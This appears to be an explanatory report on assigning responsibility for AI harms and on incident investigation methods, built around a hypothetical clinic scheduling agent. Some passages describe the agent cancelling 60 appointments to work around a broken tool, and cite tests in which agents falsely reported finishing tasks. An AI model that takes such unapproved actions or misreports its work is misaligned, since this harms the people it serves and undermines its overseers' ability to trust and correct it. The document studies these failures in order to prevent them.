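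Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller for treating the culpability gap as nothing new. Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault, and that we accept this as long as the builders took reasonable precautions. The same could be true of AI if its makers keep the risk as low as is technically feasible. The comparison is good, but someone has to decide what was feasible. If engineers decide, they may sincerely conclude that they did everything anyone could expect. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that, for much the same reason, courts hearing medical negligence cases have become less willing to rely only on the opinion of other doctors.

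### Kiener's abundance

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that there is no responsibility gap. On his view, people are answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against that type of harm. He calls this strict moral answerability, and it develops Duff's idea that people must answer even for accidents.

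Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling for him to tell the parents that the accident was just one of those things and had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when you can't act on it. If you had good reason to take your children to the beach today and couldn't, you should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, so the next best thing includes telling the parents what happened and how he had tried to drive safely.

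When an AI system does harm, the engineers, testers, safety consultants and user may all have contributed, and all had some duty to guard against harm of that type. Kiener holds that each of them is fully answerable, rather than answerable for a share that shrinks as more people are involved. Someone whose backup system would also have failed but never came into operation is not answerable, because that system caused nothing. But nobody can question everyone who worked on a large AI system, and it would be unfair to pick a few at random. Kiener suggests that people can volunteer to answer for the harm, which allows others to question them without treating them unfairly.

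This view fits the claim that developers foresaw the class of behaviour, because the duty concerns a type of harm rather than a particular event. The developer of the clinic's agent is answerable for the 2087 appointments whether or not anyone thought of that date. The view works less well for a completely new type of harm. Kiener can appeal to a general duty to guard against the risks normally associated with an activity, but a risk that nobody has noticed isn't yet one of those.

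It also answers a different question from the one Matthias asked, which was whom we may fairly blame. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for the harms they cause, it isn't clear what we would still need blame for, though he accepts that blame may be appropriate when an investigation finds fault. Anyone who thinks resentment is central to responsibility will find this reply unsatisfying. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think that much of the argument about gaps is really this older disagreement.

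### Danaher's welcome gaps

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks some of them are good. People faced with a tragic choice may tell themselves that it isn't really tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Danaher argues that machines make it easier to pass the choice on, but only if we accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the result.

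A hospital might use a program to decide which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. The staff may be relieved that none of them has to choose. But the hospital foresaw this kind of decision, because it bought the program to make it, so it is still responsible for delegating the decision and for the rule the program follows. Sparing people a tragic choice also doesn't excuse most incidents, because most involve no such choice, as when a model scheduled a dental check-up for 2087.

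### The nearest human

When a system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even if that person had limited control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a moral crumple zone. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company that made it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

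Only the safety driver faced criminal charges after Uber's fatal test drive in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the driver had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works. So a person can be at fault and still be in the crumple zone, if the blame stops with them.

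Uber had put a driver in the car because it expected the software to fail sometimes, and this precaution depended on the driver staying alert. Kroll and colleagues think that much current work on AI safety repeats the pattern by passing responsibility to front-line developers and users.

### Blaming the system itself

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, suggest that we could sometimes blame the machine. They don't claim that present systems deserve it. Their argument, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, is roughly this:

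1. Blame does several useful things.
2. If it would still do enough of them when aimed at a new kind of target, we have some reason to aim it there.
3. Blaming an AI system can do several of them.
4. So we have some reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh.

Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety. Blaming the car might one day change its behaviour, if engineers build systems that learn from blame. Even if it can't learn, pedestrians who blame it can protest that their safety matters, show the people around them what they value, and start a conversation about how cars should behave. People blame dead slaveholders for similar reasons, even though the slaveholders can't respond. Blaming someone who doesn't deserve it is usually unfair, but Altehenger and Menges think this matters much less for an AI system because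 blame probably doesn't harm it.

One objection is that blaming the car lets the company off too easily. The paper gives three replies. First, the reason to blame the system has to be weighed against other reasons, so sometimes we should blame only the company. Second, sometimes no person or company is at fault, so blaming the car lets nobody off. Third, sometimes it matters to respond on the spot, for example to show solidarity with a victim, when the people really at fault aren't there.

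The second reply is weaker than it looks if developers usually foresaw the class of behaviour, because there are then fewer cases in which no person or company is to blame. It is also unclear why pedestrians should protest to the car when they could make the same protest to the company that let it drive like that, which might act on it.

Whether blaming an AI system leads people to blame the company that made it less is an empirical question. Killoran and Park cite research that found people see human-like agency in modern AI systems, and they think this makes the systems attractive targets for blame. But they give no sample sizes or effect sizes, and people who blame the system more don't necessarily blame the company less. To test that, researchers would have to describe the same accident to two groups, make the system seem to have a mind in only one version, and ask separately how much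 each group blames the company.

Killoran and Park firmly reject the idea that AI systems can be responsible, but they think companies should study what people say when they blame one. "I don't know how it works" suggests the system is too opaque, and "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests it leaves people too little authority. Moral condemnation suggests it has broken a norm people care about. This seems a sensible way to sort complaints, but it is less reliable for finding causes, since patients who don't know how the clinic's agent works may have lost their appointments to an ordinary software fault.

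### Records kept in advance

After an incident, a company may say that nobody could have foreseen it, while its critics say it was obvious. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to oversee agents that take too many small actions for anyone to approve each one, which would also make such disputes easier to settle. Before the agent starts, the person in charge writes an agenda that sets out its purposes, what it may do, what it should take into account and when it must stop and ask. The system records what the agent does and the reasons it gives. The person then checks these records against the agenda and revises the agenda.

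Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles email for a scientist who leads a research group. Over some weeks, it declines so many meetings that a student loses supervision. They ask whether the agenda protected what a research leader has a duty to protect, and whether the scientist checked the records as often as the risks required. They don't ask whether the scientist foresaw any particular refusal, since the point of having the agent was to avoid reading every message.

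Suppose the clinic's agenda required the agent to ask before moving more than five appointments, and the records show that it moved 60 without asking. If the clinic set and checked that limit properly, the provider is responsible for the system's failure to enforce it. Now suppose the agenda set no limit, but the previous week's records show that the agent moved 12 appointments to odd dates. The clinic had a warning about this kind of behaviour, and somebody was at fault for not reading it or not acting on it. If the agenda was reasonable, the provider's system worked as it should and the earlier records showed nothing strange, there may be nobody to blame. The clinic still owes its patients an explanation, which the records will help it give.

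An agenda written in March is evidence of what the clinic had thought of by then. A manager's memory in June is weaker evidence, because what happened in May may have heavily influenced it. The clinic would also need the calendar's own log in addition to the agent's account. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they hadn't.

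The proposal has limits, most of which Baum and colleagues acknowledge. A company can write an agenda and file inspection reports that everyone ignores, and the paperwork will make it look more in control than it is. Baum and colleagues cover one person overseeing one or more agents, and leave cases with several overseers, or with agents that negotiate with each other, for later work, so the problem of many hands is still largely unsolved. The records can show who must explain a harm, but not who must pay for it. A clinic that writes down every risk it can think of also creates evidence that someone may later use to blame it, which gives a cautious manager a reason to keep the list short.

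## How does a just culture decide who should be sanctioned?

A just culture promises not to punish honest mistakes, but the promise doesn't cover recklessness or intent to harm. The clinic's investigator needs the on-call worker to describe the dismissed alert honestly, and the worker will first want to know what happens to people who admit mistakes. Promising to punish nobody would probably get the fullest account, but it would also protect an employee who had deleted appointments out of spite.

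James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the idea while studying organisational accidents, which are disasters in complex systems such as airlines and nuclear plants to which many people contribute. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, argued roughly as follows:

1. An organisation that rarely has accidents can stay wary only by collecting information about errors and near misses.
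2. Much of that information has to come from the people who made the errors.
3. They won't volunteer it if they expect punishment.
4. But a blanket amnesty would lack credibility with the workforce, and most people would think it unjust.
5. So the organisation should protect most people who report, and make clear in advance what it will still punish.

Reason thought that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts would turn out to be blameless. The hard part is identifying the rest.

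### Reason's culpability questions

Reason proposed a series of questions, which the investigator asks about each unsafe act separately:

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it is sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs? If so, was there a medical reason?
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If so, was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? Someone who broke a good procedure may have been reckless. If the procedure was bad, the fault lies more with the system.
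4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same?
5. If not, do poor training, poor selection or inexperience explain the error? If they do, the person is largely blameless. If they don't, the person may have been negligent.
6. If a colleague would have done the same, does this person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but a history suggests retraining or a different job.

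A 1975 case shows how the second question can be complicated. The co-pilot of a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi misheard an instruction and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the height of the airfield. The captain reacted just in time. The co-pilot had been treating a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that caused drowsiness. Reason considered this reprehensible but less blameworthy than taking drugs for fun.

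The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone of similar training and experience, who sees only what the person saw at the time, and asks whether the replacement would have acted differently. Reason also suggested asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they wouldn't have made the same kind of mistake. If they can't be sure, blame is inappropriate.

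Failing the test doesn't settle whether someone should be sanctioned, because the fifth question still applies. A technician's faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster of 1988. A properly trained technician would not have wired it that way, but this one was hardworking, largely self-taught and poorly supervised. Reason therefore attributed the error mainly to the system.

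In the clinic, the questions clear the engineer quickly but leave more doubt about the other two.

| Question | Engineer | Manager | On-call worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended the harm? | No | No | No |
| Alcohol or drugs? | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Knowingly broke a workable procedure? | No, unless the template came with a warning | Yes, if a reviewer was available before the deadline | Only if a rule required staff to open every alert |
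| Would a colleague have done the same? | Yes, others used the template | Perhaps, if managers often skip reviews | Probably, if most alerts were false |
| Poor training or inexperience? | Doesn't arise | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Likely result | Blameless | Possibly reckless | Probably blameless |

### Marx's three categories

David Marx, an aircraft engineer who became a lawyer, brought the idea of a just culture to American hospitals. In *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, Marx (2001) used four labels for behavior: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation of a rule. He used invented cases to show that recklessness and knowing violation do not always occur together.

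In one case, a phlebotomist, a worker who draws blood, quickly turns off a bright light that is annoying the patient and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, though she knows the rules require labelling at the bedside. A nurse puts an unlabelled tube down nearby, the phlebotomist labels it by mistake, and the patient later has a bad reaction to a transfusion. In another case, a technologist who dislikes her supervisor skips a safety check and forges a colleague's initials to hide it. The blood is correct and nobody is harmed. Both women knowingly broke a rule, and only the first caused an injury, but most people would think the second behaved much worse. Marx argues that this is because we react to the risks people knowingly take.

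He also criticised hospitals for basing discipline on outcomes. One hospital in Texas gave nurses points for medication errors, and a nurse with more than 55 points could lose their job. An error that did no harm added 5 points for its outcome, while one that killed a patient added 70. The hospital could therefore dismiss a careful nurse whose error happened to kill a patient and keep a drunk nurse whose error did no harm.

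By 2007, when PSNet published *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, Marx was using the three categories that many hospitals now know. Human error is inadvertent, like driving faster than you meant to. At-risk behaviour is choosing a shortcut without seeing the risk or while believing it is justified. Reckless behaviour is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

The patient safety organisation ECRI sets out a response to each category in *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*. Managers should console people who make errors and redesign the system around them. They should coach people who take risky shortcuts, and remove whatever makes the shortcut attractive. They should discipline people only for recklessness. ECRI adds that sending round the policy again doesn't count as coaching, because people who take shortcuts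 usually know the rule already and have stopped noticing the danger.

The clinic manager may receive more lenient treatment under this scheme than under Reason's questions. The manager knowingly broke a procedure, which may be reckless under Reason's third question. ECRI's test is whether someone knowingly disregarded a risk, and it classifies most knowing violations of rules as only at-risk behaviour. If the manager thought the review was a formality, the right response would be coaching and a change to whatever made the deadline matter more than the review.

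### Where careful reviewers could disagree

Suppose two investigators agree on every recorded fact about the manager's conduct. The first argues that the manager must have seen the risk, because everyone knows why reviews exist and a reviewer was free that afternoon, and recommends discipline. The second finds that reviewers had approved the standard template every time, concludes that the manager saw no risk worth worrying about, and recommends coaching. They disagree about what the manager was thinking, which the clinic's records don't show, and the manager has an obvious reason to say that the danger never came to mind.

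Oddly, this means that a manager who worried about the patients and went ahead anyway could face discipline, while one who never thought about them would get coaching. Marx's 2001 category of negligence covered the second manager, who should have seen the risk. Marx quoted a commentary on American criminal law which argues, much as Schlick did, that the threat of punishment gives people a motive to take care. But Marx thought experience in aviation favoured letting negligent people come forward over threatening them with punishment.

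The judgment about the on-call worker depends on who counts as a comparable person. An experienced engineer might have opened the alert, while a receptionist covering the shift probably wouldn't have known what it meant. The reviewers also know that the alert was real, which makes it hard for them to imagine seeing it as one of forty alerts.

In the PSNet interview, Marx said that the local culture ultimately decides what counts as reckless. Everyone would call a surgeon reckless for not scrubbing before an operation, he said, yet doctors on their rounds cleaned their hands only about half the time and nobody took action. A hospital can declare a shortcut reckless, but unless it enforces the rule, staff will drift back to the shortcut. The substitution test has a similar weakness, because if every manager at the clinic skips reviews, this manager passes. That may be fair to the manager, but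 the clinic should be more worried, since the next launch will probably go ahead without a review too.

Status can also influence reviewers. Marx's company asked hospital staff how a doctor and a nurse should be held accountable for the same lapse in hand hygiene, and got very different answers for the two. Senior people at the clinic might similarly find it easier to imagine themselves in the manager's place than in the on-call worker's.

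### How aviation separates investigation from blame

Aviation avoids some of these problems by having one group of people investigate accidents and another assign blame. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for accident investigations in *Annex 13*. Under the 2010 edition, prevention is the "sole objective" of an investigation, which must be "separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings to apportion blame or liability". In March 2026, ICAO repeated that prevention is the sole purpose when it strengthened the rules on investigators' conflicts of interest.

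Investigators must not release witness statements or cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than the investigation, but a country's justice authorities can override this rule if they decide that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the damage to present and future investigations. A pilot's statements to an investigator are therefore well protected, but they could still be disclosed.

The U.S. Code also provides that no part of a finished National Transportation Safety Board accident report may be "admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" over anything the report mentions. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a party argued that it was relying only on the report's factual findings, but the court struck out the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied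 on It*. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence.

For smaller incidents, American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. NASA staff remove the pilot's identity and destroy the original report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can discipline pilots, offers an incentive to report. Under the terms Reason quotes from a 1985 circular, a pilot who reported within 10 days would escape a fine or a suspended licence if the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate" and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years.

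Under those terms, the engineer would qualify for protection and the manager would not. Marx thought it was a mistake to exclude every deliberate violation, because they are common. One American airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a deliberate violation. If workers lose protection by admitting they broke a rule, they will say they followed it, and investigators won't learn why people ignore it.

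A single company can partly separate learning from punishment. Reason describes how British Airways scanned its flight recorders for unusual events. When an event was serious enough, a representative of the pilots' union discussed it with the crew without telling management who they were. The airline could learn from the flight without first deciding whether anybody deserved punishment.

European Union Regulation 376/2014, which covers the reporting of aviation incidents, defines just culture as one that doesn't punish front-line staff for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but in which "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". Read literally, "wilful violations" would include the manager's skipped review, even if the manager sincerely thought skipping it was harmless. So the European definition and ECRI's guidance could lead to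 opposite results, although both describe what they call just culture.

### Dekker's objection

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, thinks that all this attention to the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct misses the main problem. His objection can be set out like this:

1. Nobody can observe negligence or recklessness in an act in the way one can observe that an alert was dismissed. People apply these labels afterwards, usually knowing how things turned out.
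2. A manager, a prosecutor and a colleague can reasonably apply different labels to the same act.
3. So the label that counts is the one applied by whoever has the authority.
4. So the organisation should worry less about where the line is, and more about who draws it and how well they understand the work.

At the clinic, the director who set the deadline might also judge the manager. The director would have an interest in calling the manager reckless, because the alternative is that the deadline was unreasonable. Giving the decision to someone else might remove that interest, which better definitions wouldn't do.

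Step 3 is easy to overstate, because a label isn't arbitrary just because people disagree about it. Almost anyone would condemn the technologist who forged her colleague's initials. Dekker's objection is much stronger in cases like the manager's, where the facts leave room for judgement and the person judging has something to lose.

Dekker also proposes an approach he calls restorative, in which investigators ask who was hurt, what they need and whose duty it is to meet that need. Conventional inquiries focus instead on which rule was broken, who broke it and what they deserve. It is fairly clear that the 60 patients need new appointments and a truthful explanation, and that the clinic and the manager should provide them. If colleagues have spent the week blaming the on-call worker for everything, that worker may also have been hurt and may need the clinic to correct the story.

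This fills a gap in Reason's scheme, because none of his questions is about the patients. It is partly backward-looking, since finding out who was hurt and who owes them something means establishing what happened. But it emphasizes answerability and repair, and it lets the manager do something more useful than accept a punishment.

The usual reply is that some conduct warrants a sanction whatever else happens. Reason doubted that punishment teaches people much, and thought that delayed punishment generally causes resentment without improving behaviour. He still wanted to punish the few who do something egregious. Front-line workers usually know who the habitual rule-breakers are, and lose faith in the system when they see them go unpunished. They are also the people most likely to be hurt by a reckless colleague, so dismissing that colleague can protect them.

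Another version of the reply concerns people who know the rule and can follow it but still don't. The third edition of Dekker's *Just Culture* cites a 2009 article by two doctors, Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, who proposed that hospitals briefly suspend doctors who repeatedly fail to clean their hands despite training and warnings. The hospital could still use restorative questions to identify the patients at risk and the doctor's duty to them. But if the doctor agrees with the answers and still doesn't clean their hands, the hospital needs some way to stop them from treating patients.

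A restorative inquiry therefore still needs a line between acceptable and punishable conduct, but it can delay drawing that line until the people involved have had a chance to explain themselves and make amends. Dekker's point about who draws the line applies then too.

### Blameless postmortems

Software companies went further than Reason and Marx by leaving culpability out of the review. In 2012, John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy described the company's blameless postmortems, in which engineers who had contributed to a failure explained, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected and what they had assumed. Allspaw drew on Dekker's work and wanted to know why the action had made sense to the engineer at the time. An engineer who expects punishment leaves out those details, and then nobody can fix the conditions that made the mistake likely.

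*Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes a similar practice. Teams agree beforehand which events require a postmortem, such as data loss or an outage above a certain length. Its writers look for contributing causes without accusing any person or team of bad behaviour, and they assume everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They also list follow-up work, and senior engineers review the draft.

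Just culture and blameless postmortems both protect people who admit honest mistakes, and Allspaw presented them as compatible. But a just culture investigates whether someone's conduct was excusable, while a blameless postmortem assumes it was. In effect, Google's reviewers decide in advance that everyone passes the substitution test. This assumption avoids a lot of argument and is usually right. When it is wrong, the company has to deal with the person through another process, such as its ordinary disciplinary procedure, and employees may reasonably wonder whether what they say in the postmortem will reach that process.

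A considerate writer may also leave out people's decisions while trying to avoid blame. "The launch proceeded without a review" spares the manager's feelings but doesn't explain why there was no review. "The manager skipped the review because the deadline allowed no time for it" includes both the decision and the reason for it, so the clinic can address the reason.

### Clinical AI reviews without blame

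In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose a blameless review for AI in medicine, modelled on the conferences at which surgeons discuss deaths and complications. They want the review to be "blame-free but not accountability-free". They use "accountability" mainly to mean forward-looking responsibility, so every review must end with a corrective action, a person accountable for it, a timeline and a follow-up plan.

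The process begins when someone reports an error or near miss. Staff save the prompt, the output, the model's version and any logs. A panel from several disciplines then reconstructs what happened. If the logs are missing, the panel records that as a weakness for the institution to fix. The panel then classifies the event by what triggered it, how the AI system or the workflow around it created the risk, how this affected care, and what should change.

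Patients with rheumatoid arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. In one example, a new patient's methotrexate bottle is labeled for daily use, and her records don't include a schedule. A doctor enters the details into an AI system, which recommends a daily refill. Mui and colleagues recommend several changes without asking whether the doctor or the AI system was at fault. The changes include an automatic check of the dosing frequency in methotrexate prescriptions and a pharmacist's review of risky refills. The automatic check is a strong corrective action because it would work even if the doctor trusted the AI system's recommendation.

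There is still little evidence for the framework. Two clinicians applied its four classifications to five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 judgments, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors, who presumably already shared an understanding of the categories. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework prospectively in practice.

They address part of Dekker's worry by requiring the review body to be independent of the AI system's developers and vendors. But they don't require it to be independent of the hospital's management, which may have bought the system or set the deadline. They also tell institutions to define a threshold for referring cases to senior leaders or regulators, but include nothing like Reason's questions to help a panel decide whether someone's conduct has crossed it.

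## How do investigators get from an incident to its causes and fixes?

A review panel that has agreed not to blame anyone still has to work out why 60 patients lost their appointments. This work is usually called root-cause analysis, a structured search for the underlying conditions that produced an incident. The term covers several methods, which need different information and give different kinds of answers.

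| Method | What investigators need | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Five whys | One event and people who can explain it | A single chain of causes |
| Fault tree | A harmful outcome, the ways it can come about, and how often each happens | The combinations of events that produce the harm, and an estimate of how often they will |
| Human-factors classification | A detailed account of what people did and the conditions they worked in | Causes sorted into standard categories, so that incidents can be compared |
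| CAST | A map of who controls what, and what each of them could see | Reasons why the controls didn't prevent the harm |

### Five whys and the stopping problem

Five whys is the simplest method, and Toyota made it famous. An investigator asks why something happened, then asks why about the answer, and carries on about five times. At the clinic it might go like this:

1. Why did 60 patients lose their appointments? The agent cancelled them.
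2. Why could it do that? It had deletion rights.
3. Why did it have them? The engineer used the standard template.
4. Why did nobody take them out? The manager skipped the review.
5. Why did the manager skip it? The deadline left no time.

This takes ten minutes and explains more than "the agent made a mistake". But at step 2, a colleague might have asked why the agent was cancelling anything at all. Its calendar tool was down and it had no instructions for that, so the colleague might have ended up investigating the company that runs the calendar. Someone who asked why nobody stopped the agent would have traced the incident to the false alerts. All of these answers are true, but the method allows only one answer to each question, so it reduces several contributing causes to one.

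The length of the chain is also arbitrary. If the investigator stops after three questions, the root cause is the template. After five it is the deadline, and after six it might be the director, who had promised the board a launch date. Nothing about the events marks one of these as the root. Investigators tend to stop when they find someone to blame or a problem they know how to fix, when they run out of evidence, or when the director loses patience.

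The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-known example. At a televised hearing, the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated that a rubber seal called an O-ring would fail in the cold. An investigator who stopped there would redesign the seal, but wouldn't find or fix the reason the shuttle flew when people already knew about the hazard. According to Kroll and colleagues, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to fly to what she called the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually gets used to warning signs.

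Investigators can reasonably stop tracing causes at some point, and a good place is often the last condition that the organisation can change. In the report, they should then list the contributing causes and explain why they stopped there, instead of calling the last one "the root cause".

Hindsight makes the choice harder. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings, and each group tended to think the ending it heard had been likely all along. Asking people to ignore the ending didn't eliminate the effect.

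This is why the clinic's reviewers struggle to see the real alert as one of forty. The report's timeline may make this worse, because it will probably include that alert and leave out the thirty-nine false ones. Reconstructing the whole alert screen as the worker saw it helps, as does showing it to colleagues who haven't heard what happened. Hindsight can also narrow the fix. An investigator who knows that the agent deleted appointments may block deletions without asking what else the agent could have done to appointments.

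### A fault tree for the clinic

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile's launch controls. Analysts start with the harm, called the top event, and work down through the events that could produce it. If several events must all happen, analysts join them with an AND gate and multiply their probabilities. If any one of them would be enough, analysts use an OR gate, and for rare events they can approximate the combined probability by adding the individual ones.

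Suppose the top event is a day on which the agent wrongly cancels a lot of appointments. Three things must happen, and the numbers here are invented:

- The calendar tool fails, which happens on 2% of days, perhaps from a network fault (1.5%) or an expired password (0.5%).
- The agent works around the failure, which it does 30% of the time.
- The clinic's checks miss the workaround, which they do 50% of the time.

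The chance of harm on a given day is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.003, which comes to about 1.1 harmful days a year. The clinic can compare fixes by changing one number at a time.

| Fix | What it changes | Chance of harm per day | Harmful days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing | 0.003 | 1.1 |
| Remind staff to read alerts | Misses fall from 50% to 45% | 0.0027 | 1.0 |
| Retrain the model | Workarounds fall from 30% to 10% | 0.001 | 0.37 |
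| Enforce confirmation | Misses fall from 50% to 5% | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

Enforced confirmation means the calendar blocks the cancellation of more than five appointments until a person approves. On these numbers, it prevents about one harmful day a year, while the reminder prevents about one every nine years. Retraining the model as well would lower the rate to about 0.04 harmful days a year, or one every 27 years.

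That last figure is suspect. The 5% needs to be the miss rate on days when the calendar tool has failed and the agent has found a way round it, but the clinic probably measured it on ordinary days. If, on a fifth of the days when the tool fails, the same network fault also disables the confirmation step and the software lets every change through, the real miss rate is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.05) = 24%. That gives 0.53 harmful days a year, nearly five times the estimate in the table.

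Kroll and colleagues describe organisations making this sort of mistake on a large scale. The organisations multiply many small probabilities of failure, get a tiny number, and then ignore the risk. Each probability may come from the part's manufacturer and be based on proper maintenance, which is often the first thing a busy organisation stops doing.

The clinic's tree also omits the agent's deletion rights, because they were there every day and didn't fail. Removing them would reduce the chance of a mass deletion to zero, which no fix in the table does. But if the top event were "patients lose their appointments", the agent could still cause it by moving every appointment decades into the future. So a fault tree is most useful for comparing fixes after someone has thought carefully about what to include.

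### People and controls

Human-factors classification is better at identifying the organisation's part in an incident. The best-known version is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for aviation. It sorts causes into four levels. At the clinic, dismissing the alert would count as an unsafe act, and the stream of false alerts as a precondition for it. The skipped review would count as unsafe supervision, and the deadline as an organisational influence.

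An investigator who has to consider all four levels is less likely to stop at the on-call worker. The main benefit comes later, when a hospital group that has classified 200 incidents this way can check whether deadlines recur. Classifying a factor doesn't prove that it contributed to the incident. The manager's skipped review would count as unsafe supervision even if reviewers always approved the template and the review would have changed nothing.

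Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks accident investigators pay too much attention to things that failed. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, most likely because its legs jolted as they unfolded on the way down. The sensors registered the jolt, and the software treated it as a landing and shut off the engines while the lander was still well above the ground. The sensors and the software had both worked as specified, so a search for a broken part would have found nothing.

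Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. People and machines give instructions to whatever is below them and receive information back, and accidents happen when this control isn't good enough. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is her method for investigating accidents with this model. Investigators draw the control structure, then ask what each controller was supposed to do, what it did, and why that made sense given the information it had. Finally, they look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or a weakened safety culture.

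At the clinic, the director controls the manager partly by setting deadlines, but isn't told which launches skipped review. The manager controls launches, but may never have seen a review find a problem. The on-call worker is supposed to control the agent, but gets so many false alerts that the real ones are hard to notice. CAST might lead the clinic to send the director a monthly list of unreviewed launches, a fix that neither the five whys nor the fault tree produced.

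CAST takes a long time, needs candid answers from senior people, and produces no numbers. It can easily generate more recommendations than anyone will carry out. A sensible investigator might use CAST to find possible fixes and a fault tree to compare them, though the tree's percentages may be little better than guesses.

### Strong and weak corrective actions

Investigators in patient safety also rank fixes without estimating probabilities. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed a hierarchy that ranks fixes by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The National Patient Safety Foundation included this hierarchy in its 2015 guidance on root-cause analysis.

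| Strength | Typical actions | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Training, warnings, new policies, double checks | Email staff about reading alerts |
| Intermediate | Checklists, lighter workloads, fewer distractions, software improvements | Cut the number of false alerts |
| Stronger | Redesign, simpler processes, controls that make the wrong action impossible | Remove deletion rights from every agent |

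A car that won't shift out of park until the driver presses the brake doesn't need a sticker as a reminder. Under the guidance, each investigation should lead to at least one intermediate or stronger action, but weak actions are cheap and quick, and hospitals still often choose them.

The ranking applies to types of action, so a particular fix can be less effective than its rank suggests. If the calendar requires confirmation before every change, staff will soon approve requests without reading them, and the clinic will again depend on their vigilance.

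Retraining a model doesn't have an obvious place in the hierarchy. Training staff is a weak fix because people forget, get tired and leave. A retrained model doesn't get tired, and the change reaches every copy that the developer updates. But retraining usually only makes the bad behaviour less likely, as in the clinic's table, and the developer can't check what else has changed by reading the model's new weights. It is probably best to treat retraining as unproven until someone has tested it, and to limit the agent's permissions anyway.

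### When a model is part of the cause

All four methods are older than language models. They still work well on the template and the skipped review, but they are less helpful in explaining why the agent works around a broken tool 30% of the time, because an investigator can interview the on-call worker but can't rely on a model's explanation of its own behavior.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt human-factors methods to this problem and sort the causes of an incident into three groups.

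| Group | What it covers | A possible cause at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools) | Training that rewarded finishing tasks whatever the obstacle |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information in that particular setting | A failed calendar tool, and more access than the job needed |
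| Cognitive errors | Visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting | Treating 60 cancellations as an acceptable way to finish |

Cognitive errors come last in the chain and result from the other two groups. Ezell and colleagues stress that the label describes an agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. They illustrate the four kinds of mistake with a coding agent adding payments to a website. It might overlook existing code, or misunderstand what a subscription is and never write the code for repeat billing. It might decide to build its own card form when a safer one is available. Or it might make good decisions but forget to handle errors.

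The groups overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to use whichever one helps them find a fix. They see the framework as a source of hypotheses. To test these, investigators need three types of records: logs of all of each component's inputs and outputs, documents about the system and its recent changes, and information about the tools, including their state before and after.

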